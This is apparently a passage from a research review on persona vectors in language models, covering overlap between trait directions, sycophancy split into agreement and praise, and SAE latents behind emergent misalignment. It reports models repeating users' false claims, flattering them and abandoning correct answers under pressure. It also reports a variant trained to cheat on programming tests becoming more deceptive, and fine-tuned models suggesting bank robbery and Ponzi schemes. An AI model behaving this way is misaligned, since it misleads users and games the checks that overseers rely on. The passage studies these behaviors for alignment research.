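*PERSONA* attributes these overlaps to language patterns and cultural stereotypes in the training text, "rather than flaws in the vectors themselves". Text about calm people often describes them as steady and reliable, and text about outgoing people sometimes describes them as impulsive. A model trained on such text would represent those traits in similar ways. But the recipe may instead have created the overlap, through shared wording in the prompts, a shared tone in the answers or the preferences of the judge. Both explanations predict the same cosines, so the cosines can't show which one is right.

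The match with human ratings favors the stereotype explanation. The people who rated characters such as Hermione Granger on an online quiz had never seen the extraction prompts, so an accident of wording in those prompts would be unlikely to reproduce their judgments across tens of thousands of pairs.

But the procedure guarantees some of the match. To build each vector, Geng and colleagues had the model play the characters with the highest and lowest human ratings on that scale. If people rate the same characters as both warm and honest, the model will play those characters for both scales, and the two vectors will overlap even if the model does not otherwise associate warmth with honesty. Geng and colleagues also built vectors from prompts that named only the trait. On the 220 scales that worked under every type of prompt, these vectors matched the human ratings at 0.635, compared with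 0.775 for prompts that named both the trait and a character, so most of the match does not depend on the characters. The difference could come from using the same characters for several scales, or from characters producing clearer examples of a trait.

Human ratings also have halo effects, so a match with them shows that the model has learned how people judge character, but not that a model trained to be calm will become more dependable.

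Tone is harder to rule out. Geng and colleagues took quoted lines from 256 characters whom they had not used to build the vectors, projected the model's activations on those lines onto the 385 directions, and compared the resulting profiles with human ratings. The median correlation was 0.328, so the directions carry over to new text. But some characters' projections matched their manner of speaking rather than their disposition. People rate Little John, from the Robin Hood stories, as warm, but his blunt lines scored as cold and self-interested. Denny Crane, a lawyer in a television series, talks confidently and scored as focused and precise, while people rate him as absent-minded. This could matter for fine-tuning, since a model can easily learn a manner of speaking from a small set of examples.

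The judge's preferences look like a smaller problem. Geng and colleagues narrowed their selection to the answers with the most extreme scores, or to the top 10, 20 or 30 at each end of a scale. On the 112 traits they could compare, the resulting maps correlated with the original at 0.958 or higher. These answers had all passed the judge's first cut, though, so the test doesn't measure how the rejected answers would have changed the map. *PERSONA* checked its judge against three human experts and found an average correlation of 0.91. The raters scored each answer for one trait, so this check would not detect a tendency to see well-organized answers as calm.

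The vectors may also overlap because of the model's default manner. In *PERSONA*, the unsteered model scored 96.1 for calmness and 93.5 for dependability. A prompt that asks for either trait can hardly change its answers, so most of the contrast must come from the prompt that forbids the trait. Both vectors then include a shift from an unusual, instructed manner back to the ordinary assistant, and they would overlap even if agitation and carelessness had nothing else in common. The unsteered model scored only 2.8 for carelessness, so the careless vector would include the same shift in the opposite direction, which fits its cosine of −0.714 with the calm vector. This method might even produce the first component in the map of Lu and colleagues, since every vector would contain a shift toward or away from the ordinary assistant.

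This explanation could apply to many traits. Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" if the model scores at least 70 for it without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. All nine of their task-related traits, such as resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The explanation works less well for outgoing and careless, because the unsteered model scored 45.4 for outgoingness, so its score could rise or fall.

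Researchers could test the explanation by collecting answers under no instruction and splitting each vector into two parts:

positive − negative = (positive − default) + (default − negative)

The calm and dependable vectors may overlap mainly because both include a shift away from the assistant's usual manner. This shared component would have to be large. If it accounts for the whole cosine of 0.751 and has the same share in both vectors, it must make up about 75% of the squared length of each.

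### Tests that could separate the explanations

The *PERSONA* steering data allow a partial test for the nervous and careless traits. At a coefficient of 1, the careless vector raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 83.8. At a coefficient of 2, the nervous vector raised carelessness only to 18.2, though it raised nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.601, so if they are about the same length, the nervous vector at that strength moves the model 2 × 0.601, or 1.2 units, along the careless direction. That is further than the careless vector moved it at a coefficient of 1, yet carelessness rose by 15 points instead of 81.

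The part that the nervous and careless vectors share is probably not what makes a model careless. This conclusion would be weaker if the nervous vector is much shorter than the careless one, which it could be, or if nervousness has effects that counteract carelessness, as it might by making the model check details twice. In all of these cases, a model that fine-tuning made nervous would score much higher on the careless direction while becoming only slightly more careless.

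The two vectors also had opposite effects on safety. Without steering, the model gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of the prompts in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The careless vector raised this rate to 29.1%, and the nervous vector lowered it to 21.1%. The differences are small, and *PERSONA* gives no error margins for them. Still, one would ordinarily expect strongly overlapping vectors to change the rate in the same direction.

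A more direct test would control how the traits are combined in the texts. Researchers could write or select equal numbers of answers that are calm and dependable, calm and careless, nervous and dependable, and nervous and careless. The calm vector would be the mean activation over all the calm answers minus the mean over all the nervous ones, and the dependable vector would be the mean over all the dependable answers minus the mean over all the careless ones. Each set would be balanced on the other trait. If the overlap between the vectors disappears, it came from the way the traits occurred together in the original answers. If it persists, the model represents a calm text as more dependable even when the text describes missed deadlines.

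The balanced design would not show why the traits occurred together. A model that associates calm with dependability may write dependable characters whenever a prompt asks for calm, so a stereotype can produce overlap through the answers. To separate this effect from the wording of the prompts, a laboratory could build the calm vector with one set of prompts, questions and judge, and the dependable vector with an entirely different set. Any overlap that remains can't come from wording that only one set contains. In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, this overlap is the correlation between different traits measured by different methods. The laboratory would compare it with the overlap between two calm vectors, one built from each set.

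Geng and colleagues provide part of this comparison. They built several directions for each trait, each from a different pair of characters, and the directions for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.595. This figure probably understates the agreement, because a single pair of characters gives a noisy direction. Still, it is lower than the 0.751 between calm and dependable in *PERSONA*, where one procedure produced both vectors. In Geng and colleagues' map, different traits had a median correlation of 0.003. The researchers chose arbitrarily which end of each scale came first, so positive and negative values cancel, and the low median doesn't show that different traits hardly overlap.

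### Regression, mean differences and highest variance

The overlap also depends on the calculation that turns activations into a direction. Suppose a model stores calmness in one coordinate and dependability in another, so that a character's activation is simply (calmness, dependability). Across the characters that researchers ask it to play, both coordinates have variance 1 and they correlate at 0.75. Three common calculations then give three different results from the same activations:

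| Calculation | Calm direction | Dependable direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0.75) | (0.75, 1) | 0.96 |
| Regression | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Highest variance | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

The difference of means compares calm characters with nervous ones. Characters who are one unit calmer are on average 0.75 units more dependable, so the direction includes both coordinates. Regression finds the weights that best predict the calmness score. The first coordinate predicts it perfectly, so the second gets no weight. The highest-variance calculation does not use the scores. It finds the direction along which the characters differ most, so it gives the same direction for both traits.

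Regression correctly shows that the model stores calmness and dependability separately, while the difference of means correctly shows that calm characters in this sample tend to be dependable. The training data determines which result is more useful for fine-tuning. If a developer trains the model on answers from calm characters in the same sample, those answers will also be more dependable than average, so both traits are likely to rise even though the model stores them separately.

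In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) compared regression with the highest-variance calculation on real activations. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain each answer. They then used the explanations as character descriptions, had the model answer ten general questions as each character, and recorded its activations. For each trait, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fit a regression to predict the score from the average.

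The regression directions for different traits overlapped little, but this is weak evidence that the traits are unrelated. In the toy example, regression gave a cosine of zero for traits that correlated at 0.75. Regression also adjusts for how the activations vary together, so the earlier caution about whitening applies here.

The regression also had little data. Each trait has ten items with five possible answers, so a trait can take at most 41 different total scores. The regression therefore had at most 41 averaged points in a space of thousands of dimensions, where many directions fit equally well. Noise in the chosen directions would make them look more orthogonal. The directions can't be pure noise, because they also separated adjectives that describe the high and low ends of each trait, and directions for the same trait from different parts of the text agreed reasonably well.

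Frising and Balcells report, without giving figures, that the highest-variance directions for different traits tended to align. This result is likely whatever the model has learned about personality, because the same characters answered the same questions for every trait, so the main source of variation would be nearly the same each time. Frising and Balcells suggest that the highest-variance direction contains no information about the traits. It was almost perpendicular to the regression directions at the last token of the prompt, and it did not steer the model reliably.

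Their contrast leads them to ask whether models encode personality as several independent factors or as one shared structure with small deviations. The two calculations can't answer this, because the amount of overlap depends largely on which one is used. Most persona vectors use the difference of means, which includes whatever tends to accompany the trait. Both *PERSONA* and the map of Lu and colleagues use it, so traits could overlap heavily in them even if the model stores each one separately.

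A regression direction can also detect a trait without giving much control over it. Frising and Balcells steered a model with their extraversion direction while it chose five of ten statements to describe itself. The direction computed from activations averaged over the prompt steadily shifted its choices from introverted to extraverted statements. Steering had no visible effect on these choices when the prompt also described an extraverted character, and open-ended answers changed little with or without that description. The *PERSONA* vectors changed open-ended answers far more. The two projects used different models, steering methods and strengths, so the way they calculated the directions may not explain the difference. But a direction that isolates what identifies a trait could leave out the accompanying changes that make the trait noticeable in an answer.

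### Removing the overlap and steering with pairs

If the overlap between two vectors is an artifact, removing it should leave a vector that still produces the trait. Making the calm vector orthogonal to the dependable vector removes 56% of its squared length, leaving it 0.66 times as long. The shorter length alone would weaken steering at the same coefficient, so a fair test has to restore the original length. If the restored vector still steers poorly, the removed part contributed to calmness and was not just an artifact. If it steers well, the traits may still be linked, since in *Behavioral Couplings* an untargeted behavior survived the removal of its direction.

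Bhandari and colleagues computed five trait directions by taking the difference between mean activations for texts labeled high and low in each trait, then combining the results across layers. They kept the components that the directions share, which retain over 95% of what they call inter-trait energy, and concluded that personality traits occupy a shared low-rank subspace. But five vectors span at most five dimensions, so the subspace had to be small. Projecting the vectors onto a shared subspace also does not make them orthogonal. If the subspace contains all five, the projection leaves the cosines between them unchanged.

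Steering with two vectors at once is another way to study how traits interact. *PERSONA* added its inventive and nervous vectors, which it treats as approximately orthogonal, each at a coefficient of 1. Inventiveness reached 87.9 and nervousness 44.8, compared with 88.4 and 45.6 when each vector was used alone. Carelessness rose to 11.2, exactly the sum expected from the two separate effects. *PERSONA* also held the outgoing vector at 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. Both experiments suggest that vectors with little overlap can act almost independently at moderate strength. Neither shows what happens with a pair like calm and dependable.

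Zeng and colleagues tested pairs more systematically, steering Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits and using each vector at the highest strength in their range. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below the score it reached alone. A pair was dominant if one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other fell by more than 20 points, and destructive if both fell by more than 20. Three of the 19 traits were natural, meaning this model showed them without steering. None of the 51 pairs that included a natural trait was destructive, but some pairs of the other traits were.

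The labels are approximate. If two traits each score 90 alone and 60 together, the pair meets the definitions of both dominant and destructive. The scores also come from one judge, gpt-oss-20b, which Zeng and colleagues compared with another judge on three traits.

Overlap between the vectors could itself cause some of the failures. When two vectors of equal length have a cosine of c, their sum is √(2 + 2c) times as long as either one, which is 1.41 times for a cosine of 0 and 1.87 times for 0.751. Adding the vectors for two closely related traits therefore moves the model's activations further from normal than adding those for two unrelated traits, and at high strength this may degrade the text. A destructive result that looks like a conflict between traits could then come from their similarity. Repeating the experiment with the combined vector scaled to a fixed length would distinguish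 these two explanations.

To test whether two traits are linked, steering with one trait's vector and scoring the other trait is more informative than steering with both vectors. In *PERSONA*, calm and dependable already score near the top of their scales, so the test has to subtract a vector to reveal a link. A coefficient of −1 lowered calmness from 96.1 to 54.8. If dependability also fell, and the judge scored it on what the answers said about deadlines and promises rather than on their tone, the overlap between the two vectors would correspond to a link in behavior.

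## Sycophancy separated into agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied agreement and praise, two parts of sycophancy that many studies treat as one trait. They used a balanced design like the one suggested above for calm and dependable, then steered with the direction for each.

### Three behaviors in one subtraction problem

Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the model's answer. If the model answers 5, it shows sycophantic agreement, which means repeating a user's false claim. If the user had said 6 and the model had answered 6, that would be genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the answer is right. The reply "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5" contains both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

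A model that answers 5 might just be bad at subtraction, so Vennemeyer and colleagues first asked each question neutrally. They kept a question only if the model gave the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next-best answer and produced it in at least 80% of 50 samples.

The researchers used nine datasets. The largest has 8,000 arithmetic problems, and each of the other eight has about 4,000 simple claims. These cover which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, negated versions of both, which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and general claims that are true or counterfactual. The researchers varied the correctness of the user's claim and the presence of praise independently, so praise was equally common with both kinds of agreement. They added the praise as ready-made phrases and included near misses such as "perfectly adequate", so that the direction would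 not detect just any remark about the user. They also introduced the user as a mathematics professor, for whom praise over a subtraction problem is clearly excessive.

Each direction is a difference of means, as in a persona vector. The researchers read the activations at the very end of the answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, directions from arithmetic and from general claims had a cosine similarity of 0.68 at that position, but −0.12 two tokens earlier.

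### How the overlap depends on the layer

In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement have a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine falls to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly realign from layer 30. A researcher who looked at only one layer could therefore conclude that these are one trait or that they are unrelated, depending on the layer. The praise direction has a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

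A classifier's mistakes in Llama 3.3 70B suggest that the early layers represent whether the answer matches the user's claim, and that later layers add something that depends on whether the claim is true. In the early layers, the classifier labeled 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine but almost never confused agreement with disagreement. In the late layers, it mislabeled only 749.

A simple model shows how much the two kinds of agreement could still share. Suppose a layer represents agreement along one axis and truth along another, at right angles, and that the truth component is k times as strong as the agreement component. If all four combinations of agreement and truth are equally common, the direction for genuine agreement is proportional to (1, k) and the one for sycophantic agreement to (1, −k). Then

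cosine = (1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to k = 0.07, and a cosine of 0.07 to k = 0.93. This change between layers 10 and 25 can occur if the truth component grows until it is about as strong as the agreement component, even if the agreement component doesn't weaken. At that point, agreement still makes up 53% of the squared length of each direction.

If fine-tuning makes a variant agree more regardless of the truth, the variant moves only along the agreement axis, and both scores at layer 25 rise by 0.73 for each unit it moves. Across variants that differ only in this way, the scores would correlate perfectly even though the directions are almost orthogonal.

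The truth axis in this model may not be general. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in chat models, probes trained on other kinds of truth detect sycophantic lying at close to chance. The probes do better in base models, though still not well, so post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic lying less like other falsehoods. The difference between the two kinds of agreement may therefore be specific to going along with a user's mistake.

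The layer where the directions are easiest to tell apart may have little effect on behavior. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three styles of sycophancy in Gemma 2 9B. The styles were most distinct at layer 18, but removing their directions there barely changed the model's output. Removing them a few layers later was about 80 times as disruptive. It is better to report the cosine at every layer and give the most weight to layers where steering changes behavior. In Qwen3-30B, steering starts to work around layer 20, by which point the two agreement directions have already separated.

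### Why steering is a stronger test than a cosine

Two orthogonal directions can still lead to the same behavior. If a later layer adds their contributions into one signal that controls how far the model goes to please the user, steering along either direction will increase both agreement and praise. The cosine between the directions can't show this, because it is computed at one layer and doesn't measure how later layers use them. The cosine also depends on the choice of coordinates, while the behavior that follows a given change in activations does not.

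In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) separated factual sycophancy, in which the model corrects a false claim but gives in when the user objects, from opinion sycophancy, in which it gives up a neutral position and endorses the user's opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the steering vector for opinion sycophancy also changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 11 percentage points, half as much as the factual vector did, even though the cosine of −0.11 between the two vectors would alone suggest that the behaviors are independent.

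Vennemeyer and colleagues added each of their directions to the activations at one layer at a time and measured all three behaviors. They called a layer selective if the targeted behavior changed by at least 3 percentage points and by at least three times as much as either of the others, counting any side effect below 1 point as 1 point. The changes below are averages over all layers, in percentage points:

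| Model | Direction | Targeted behavior | Largest side effect | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
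| | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

The side effects are small, but those between the two kinds of agreement could hardly have been large. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model answered almost everything correctly. It agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so genuine agreement was already at its maximum and sycophantic agreement was near zero. The researchers therefore steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. If the model had only one direction for agreeing, pushing it up would increase sycophantic agreement while genuine agreement stayed at its maximum, and pushing it down would reduce genuine agreement while sycophantic agreement stayed near zero. Vennemeyer and colleagues found this pattern, so this part of the experiment can't rule out a single agreement direction.

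The evidence on praise does not have this problem. Sycophantic agreement started near zero, so steering toward praise could have raised it, but in the two Qwen models it hardly rose. The separation is less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where the average side effect was almost 8 points.

Another test does count against a single agreement direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered toward each behavior again after projecting out the directions for the other two. If both kinds of agreement relied on one direction, removing genuine agreement would prevent steering toward sycophantic agreement, but steering still worked and remained selective. They also found that removing the directions for sycophantic agreement reduced its detection to chance, while removing those for genuine agreement impaired its detection only in the early layers, where the two sets of directions nearly coincide.

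The model with separate agreement and truth axes passes all of these tests. At layer 25, steering toward sycophantic agreement would push the model about equally toward agreeing and toward a false answer. Both pushes favor repeating the user's claim when it is wrong, but they cancel out when it is right, so genuine agreement stays the same. The experiments therefore show that sycophantic agreement is more than an excess of ordinary agreement, but the two may still have a large component in common. Vennemeyer and colleagues claim only to have ruled out a single mechanism and allow for additional shared structure.

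### Smaller effects in natural conversations

The next test used questions that people often get wrong, and the user suggested an answer, such as that there is a secret military base under Denver's airport. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs and with true claims in 6.2%. Both rates could therefore rise or fall, which makes this a fairer test of whether the two kinds of agreement can be separated.

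The effects were small, even with a steering coefficient of 32, compared with 4 in the main experiments. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by 0.2. Adding the genuine direction raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. Vennemeyer and colleagues report selectivity scores of 4.5 and 2.9. These scores divide the main effect by the side effect, but side effects below 1 point count as 1, so both scores equal the main effects.

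They also tested longer conversations, in which a user keeps pressing a false belief for up to five turns. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for steering toward genuine agreement. The two directions had similar effects on how many times the model reversed its position, raising the number by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. Neither changed the rate of praise. This test used directions computed from labeled answers in the same benchmark, so it doesn't show that the directions from arithmetic and simple facts carry over to conversation.

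### What the constructed examples leave out

The unsteered model almost never agrees with false claims, so the answers in the constructed data were written in advance. The directions therefore reflect how the model represents agreement with a false claim when reading it. Steering with these directions also changes what the model writes, but that doesn't show whether a model that became sycophantic through training would have the same activations.

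The limits are more serious for praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues scored praise by having the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and having a classifier rate the adjective as negative, neutral or positive. This measures how flattering the model's description of the user is when it has to give one, so a model that never compliments users unprompted could still score high.

Praise in ordinary answers also has a different target. A follow-up paper, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), of the process ("You thought through this carefully") and of the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). It counts praise as excessive only if it goes beyond what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. In all four models tested, most excessive praise was for outcomes. Excessive praise was also rare on the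 kind of question in the earlier datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3% of its answers on chemistry and 1.3% on economics, but in 41.9% on moral reasoning.

Added compliments give only limited evidence that praise and agreement are separate in general, because a compliment such as "You are brilliant" has no bearing on whether 18 − 12 is 5. Telling a user that their moral argument is strong comes much closer to agreeing with it. A direction for that kind of praise might overlap with the agreement direction much more than the direction for added compliments does, but no one has yet reported the comparison.

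### Other ways to divide sycophancy

Vennemeyer and colleagues say that sycophancy includes more than agreement and praise. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) classifies sycophancy by what the model goes along with: a false factual claim, a judgment or line of reasoning, or an emotional state. The constructed data cover only false factual claims. A model that tells an angry user that their anger is justified may be sycophantic without repeating a false claim or praising anyone.

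Factual and opinion sycophancy, two kinds of agreement, have similar vectors in one model but not in another. Baez and colleagues found a cosine of 0.84 between the two vectors in Gemma 3 12B, compared with −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on factual sycophancy also transferred better in Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.91 on opinion sycophancy, compared with 0.61 in Llama. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random sycophantic answer above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is chance. In Gemma, steering with either vector worked about equally well on both behaviors.

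The difference between Gemma and Llama may not come entirely from the models. Baez and colleagues compared the vectors at the layer where steering worked best, layer 18 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama, and a comparison at one layer can mislead. Wording may also explain part of the overlap in Gemma. A classifier given only the words of the answers scored 0.97 and 0.91 on the two datasets, nearly as high as the probes that used activations (0.98 and 0.93). If Gemma gives in with the same phrases whether the dispute is about the Nile or about museums, that alone will make the two vectors point the same way. The words were less informative in Llama, where the classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84 and the probes scored 0.91 and 0.92.

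Jain and colleagues divided sycophancy by whether it appeared to come from warmth, approval seeking or conflict avoidance. They put Gemma 2 9B in 948 situations involving social pressure, with a persona prompt for each motive and a neutral prompt for comparison. A probe distinguished the motives perfectly from layer 14 onward. This is unsurprising, since the probe could pick up on the different wording of each persona prompt, but probes still reached 96.7% accuracy when the researchers conveyed the motive through the situation alone.

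Although the three styles are perfectly separable, their activations share a dominant sycophancy direction and differ mainly along weaker ones. A probe needs only one consistent difference to separate two groups, however much else they have in common, so perfect classification is weak evidence about whether fine-tuning would change the styles together. Jain and colleagues did not try to steer the model from one style to another, so they have no causal test of the styles like the one for agreement and praise.

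### From separate directions to separate changes in training

Selective steering shows that pushing a model along one direction can change one behavior without the other. Fine-tuning pushes the model along every direction that the training data reinforce. Suppose the agreement and praise directions are exactly orthogonal, and each training set moves a variant along the agreement direction in proportion to how many false claims its answers endorse, and along the praise direction in proportion to how many compliments they contain. If these two amounts correlate at 0.7 across the training sets, because companion chats have plenty of both and coding help has little of either, the variants' agreement and praise scores will also correlate at 0.7. The traits would then move together because of the training data, even though they are not entangled inside the model.

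Real data could easily have this effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to answer more warmly, and all became less accurate and more likely to validate users' false beliefs. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that errors rose by 11 percentage points when users stated a false belief. Part of that increase reflects a general loss of accuracy, since errors also rose by 6.8 points on the original questions. The rest suggests that training on a style can change agreement. Warmth is not the same as praise, though, and these results can't show whether the warm answers used in training also conceded more to users or whether warmth and agreement are linked within the models.

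Reading the training data may not settle this. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines a training stage of OLMo 3 7B in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Over this stage, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned when the user objected rose from 12% to 32%. Yet the data contained no clear examples of a model doing this, and a judge found agreement with the user in 5.93% of the preferred answers and 6.41% of the rejected ones.

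The cause seems to be the models that wrote the answers. In half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B, which gives in far more often than Qwen3-0.6B, the source of the rejected one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. If the larger model also flatters more, the same data could also increase praise, but Blank and colleagues measured only agreement. In other datasets, human preferences may affect the two behaviors differently. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that people on average only slightly prefer validating answers, and that the preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

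A single "sycophancy" vector would hide the difference between agreement and praise. If it combines orthogonal directions for the two in equal parts, it has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and its score rises by the same amount whether a variant has learned to flatter or to endorse mistakes. An unequal mixture is more likely. In the graded responses from *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, flattery rose more than five times as fast as conformity. If distances in activation space followed those ratings, the vector would have a cosine of 0.98 with flattery and 0.18 with conformity, and a variant that agreed with every false claim in a flat tone would barely raise its score. If the vector's score rose together with malice, no one could tell which part of sycophancy was responsible.

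A laboratory could test whether training links agreement and praise by fine-tuning variants of a model on four sets of answers: flattering corrections, flattering endorsements of false claims, plain corrections and plain endorsements. One model should write all four sets, so that they don't differ because of who wrote them. The laboratory would then measure agreement and praise separately, both in the variants' new answers and along each trait's activation direction. If variants trained on flattering corrections endorse more false claims than variants trained on plain corrections, the link can't come from examples that contain both behaviors.

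## One internal feature behind many bad behaviors

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Many such bad behaviors may share one direction even though they look unrelated, unlike sycophantic agreement and praise, which look like one trait but have separate directions.

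Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that adding or subtracting the direction of one SAE latent could produce or suppress emergent misalignment. If one latent drives all of these misaligned behaviors, they are entangled.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads an activation x and computes one number for each latent, much as a probe would. A sparsity rule then sets nearly all of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that latent's own direction and adds up the results:

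z = TopK(E(x − c))

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E holds the encoder's weights, c is a constant vector, the columns of D are the latents' directions, and TopK keeps only the k largest numbers. Training adjusts E, D and c to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x.

Suppose a toy dictionary has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and c is zero. If the encoder takes dot products, the activation (3, 4) gives the values 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, only the largest value, 5, is kept, and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exact. The first two latents could also reconstruct the activation, but both would have to be active.

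Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, with 64 latents active for each token. Unlike persona vectors, the latents' directions do not depend on a trait description or contrasting prompts, but researchers still use prompts and judges to choose which latents to study.

### Comparing a model with its variant

The search procedure is called model diffing. Wang and colleagues ran the original model and nine variants on the same 44 prompts, which included a request for ten ways to get money quickly. For each latent, they subtracted its average activation in the original model from its average in each variant. They then ranked the latents by their average increase across the variants and named each one by its rank.

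A rise shows only that a latent changed along with the behavior. To find latents that affect behavior, the researchers took the 1,000 with the largest rises and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. They then tested the 40 most effective at 15 strengths, and for each latent used the highest strength that made at most 10% of answers incoherent. Ten latents strongly increased misalignment, and subtracting them from misaligned variants reduced it. They interpreted the latents only after these tests, by reading the texts that activated them most.

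The latent with the tenth-largest increase in activation had the strongest effect on misalignment, so the size of a shift along a direction is a poor guide to its influence on behavior.

### The toxic persona latent

The fine-tuning data covered insecure code and eight other domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. For each of the eight, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and gave each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. In one question, a user described getting nosebleeds after using a sauna. The subtly wrong answer recommended a daily aspirin before each session to thin the blood.

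Fine-tuning on each of the incorrect datasets produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. When asked for ways to make quick money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

Misalignment also emerged in several domains when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for inaccurate answers that it wrote itself. This is partial evidence against the explanation that GPT-4o's wrong answers carried traces of the prompt that had asked it to be harmful, and that the variants learned a bad character from those traces, because a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer. In its reasoning, o3-mini sometimes described itself as playing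 a "bad boy" or an "edgy" persona.

The researchers called latent #10 the "toxic persona" latent, and several results support the name. In ordinary web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it responded to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that assign the model a persona. Its peak activation distinguished persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The second AUROC is the most useful evidence, because a latent for harmful content in general would have had more trouble separating two kinds of jailbreak. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with the latent, the model answered like a comically evil character.

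The latent also separated every misaligned variant from every aligned one across the fine-tuning domains. It rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the variants still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Adding only the latent's direction to the original model made the incorrect answers easier to predict and nearly all of the correct datasets harder to predict. Raising the latent therefore directly reduces the training loss on incorrect answers, so the rise is probably more than a side effect.

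The activation of the toxic persona latent does not always match the misalignment score. A GPT-4o variant trained to cheat on programming tests had higher activation and became more deceptive, but it scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Some variants trained on human-written answers gave responses that the grader labeled misaligned, even though the latent was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues think those variants had a different problem, because their misalignment rose and fell with their incoherence.

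### The same search in four other models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained another variant on good advice from the same domain. They then ranked latents by the difference between the two variants, because a comparison with the original model would include changes that both kinds of training cause.

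In each case, most of the 200 latents that rose the most had no obvious connection to harm and tracked things such as conversation structure or particular words. The researchers picked 126 candidates across the four models, mainly because their descriptions mentioned jailbreaks, harm, manipulation or sarcasm. Steering with 25 of these produced misalignment without too much incoherence. The strongest, a "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" latent in Gemma 3, led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. It ranked between 87th and 120th by how much it had risen, and across the models this rank did not predict how well steering worked.

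Vetter and colleagues also subtracted the latents from the misaligned variants. The table gives misalignment rates before and after for four of them.

| Latent | Highest rate when added to an aligned model | Medical variant | Legal variant | Security variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful Jailbreak Persona (Gemma 3) | 62.1% | 35.0% → 5.4% | 25.4% → 16.3% | 27.1% → 6.3% |
| AI Colonization Briefing (Gemma 3) | 4.4% | 35.0% → 4.2% | 25.4% → 8.8% | 27.1% → 7.1% |
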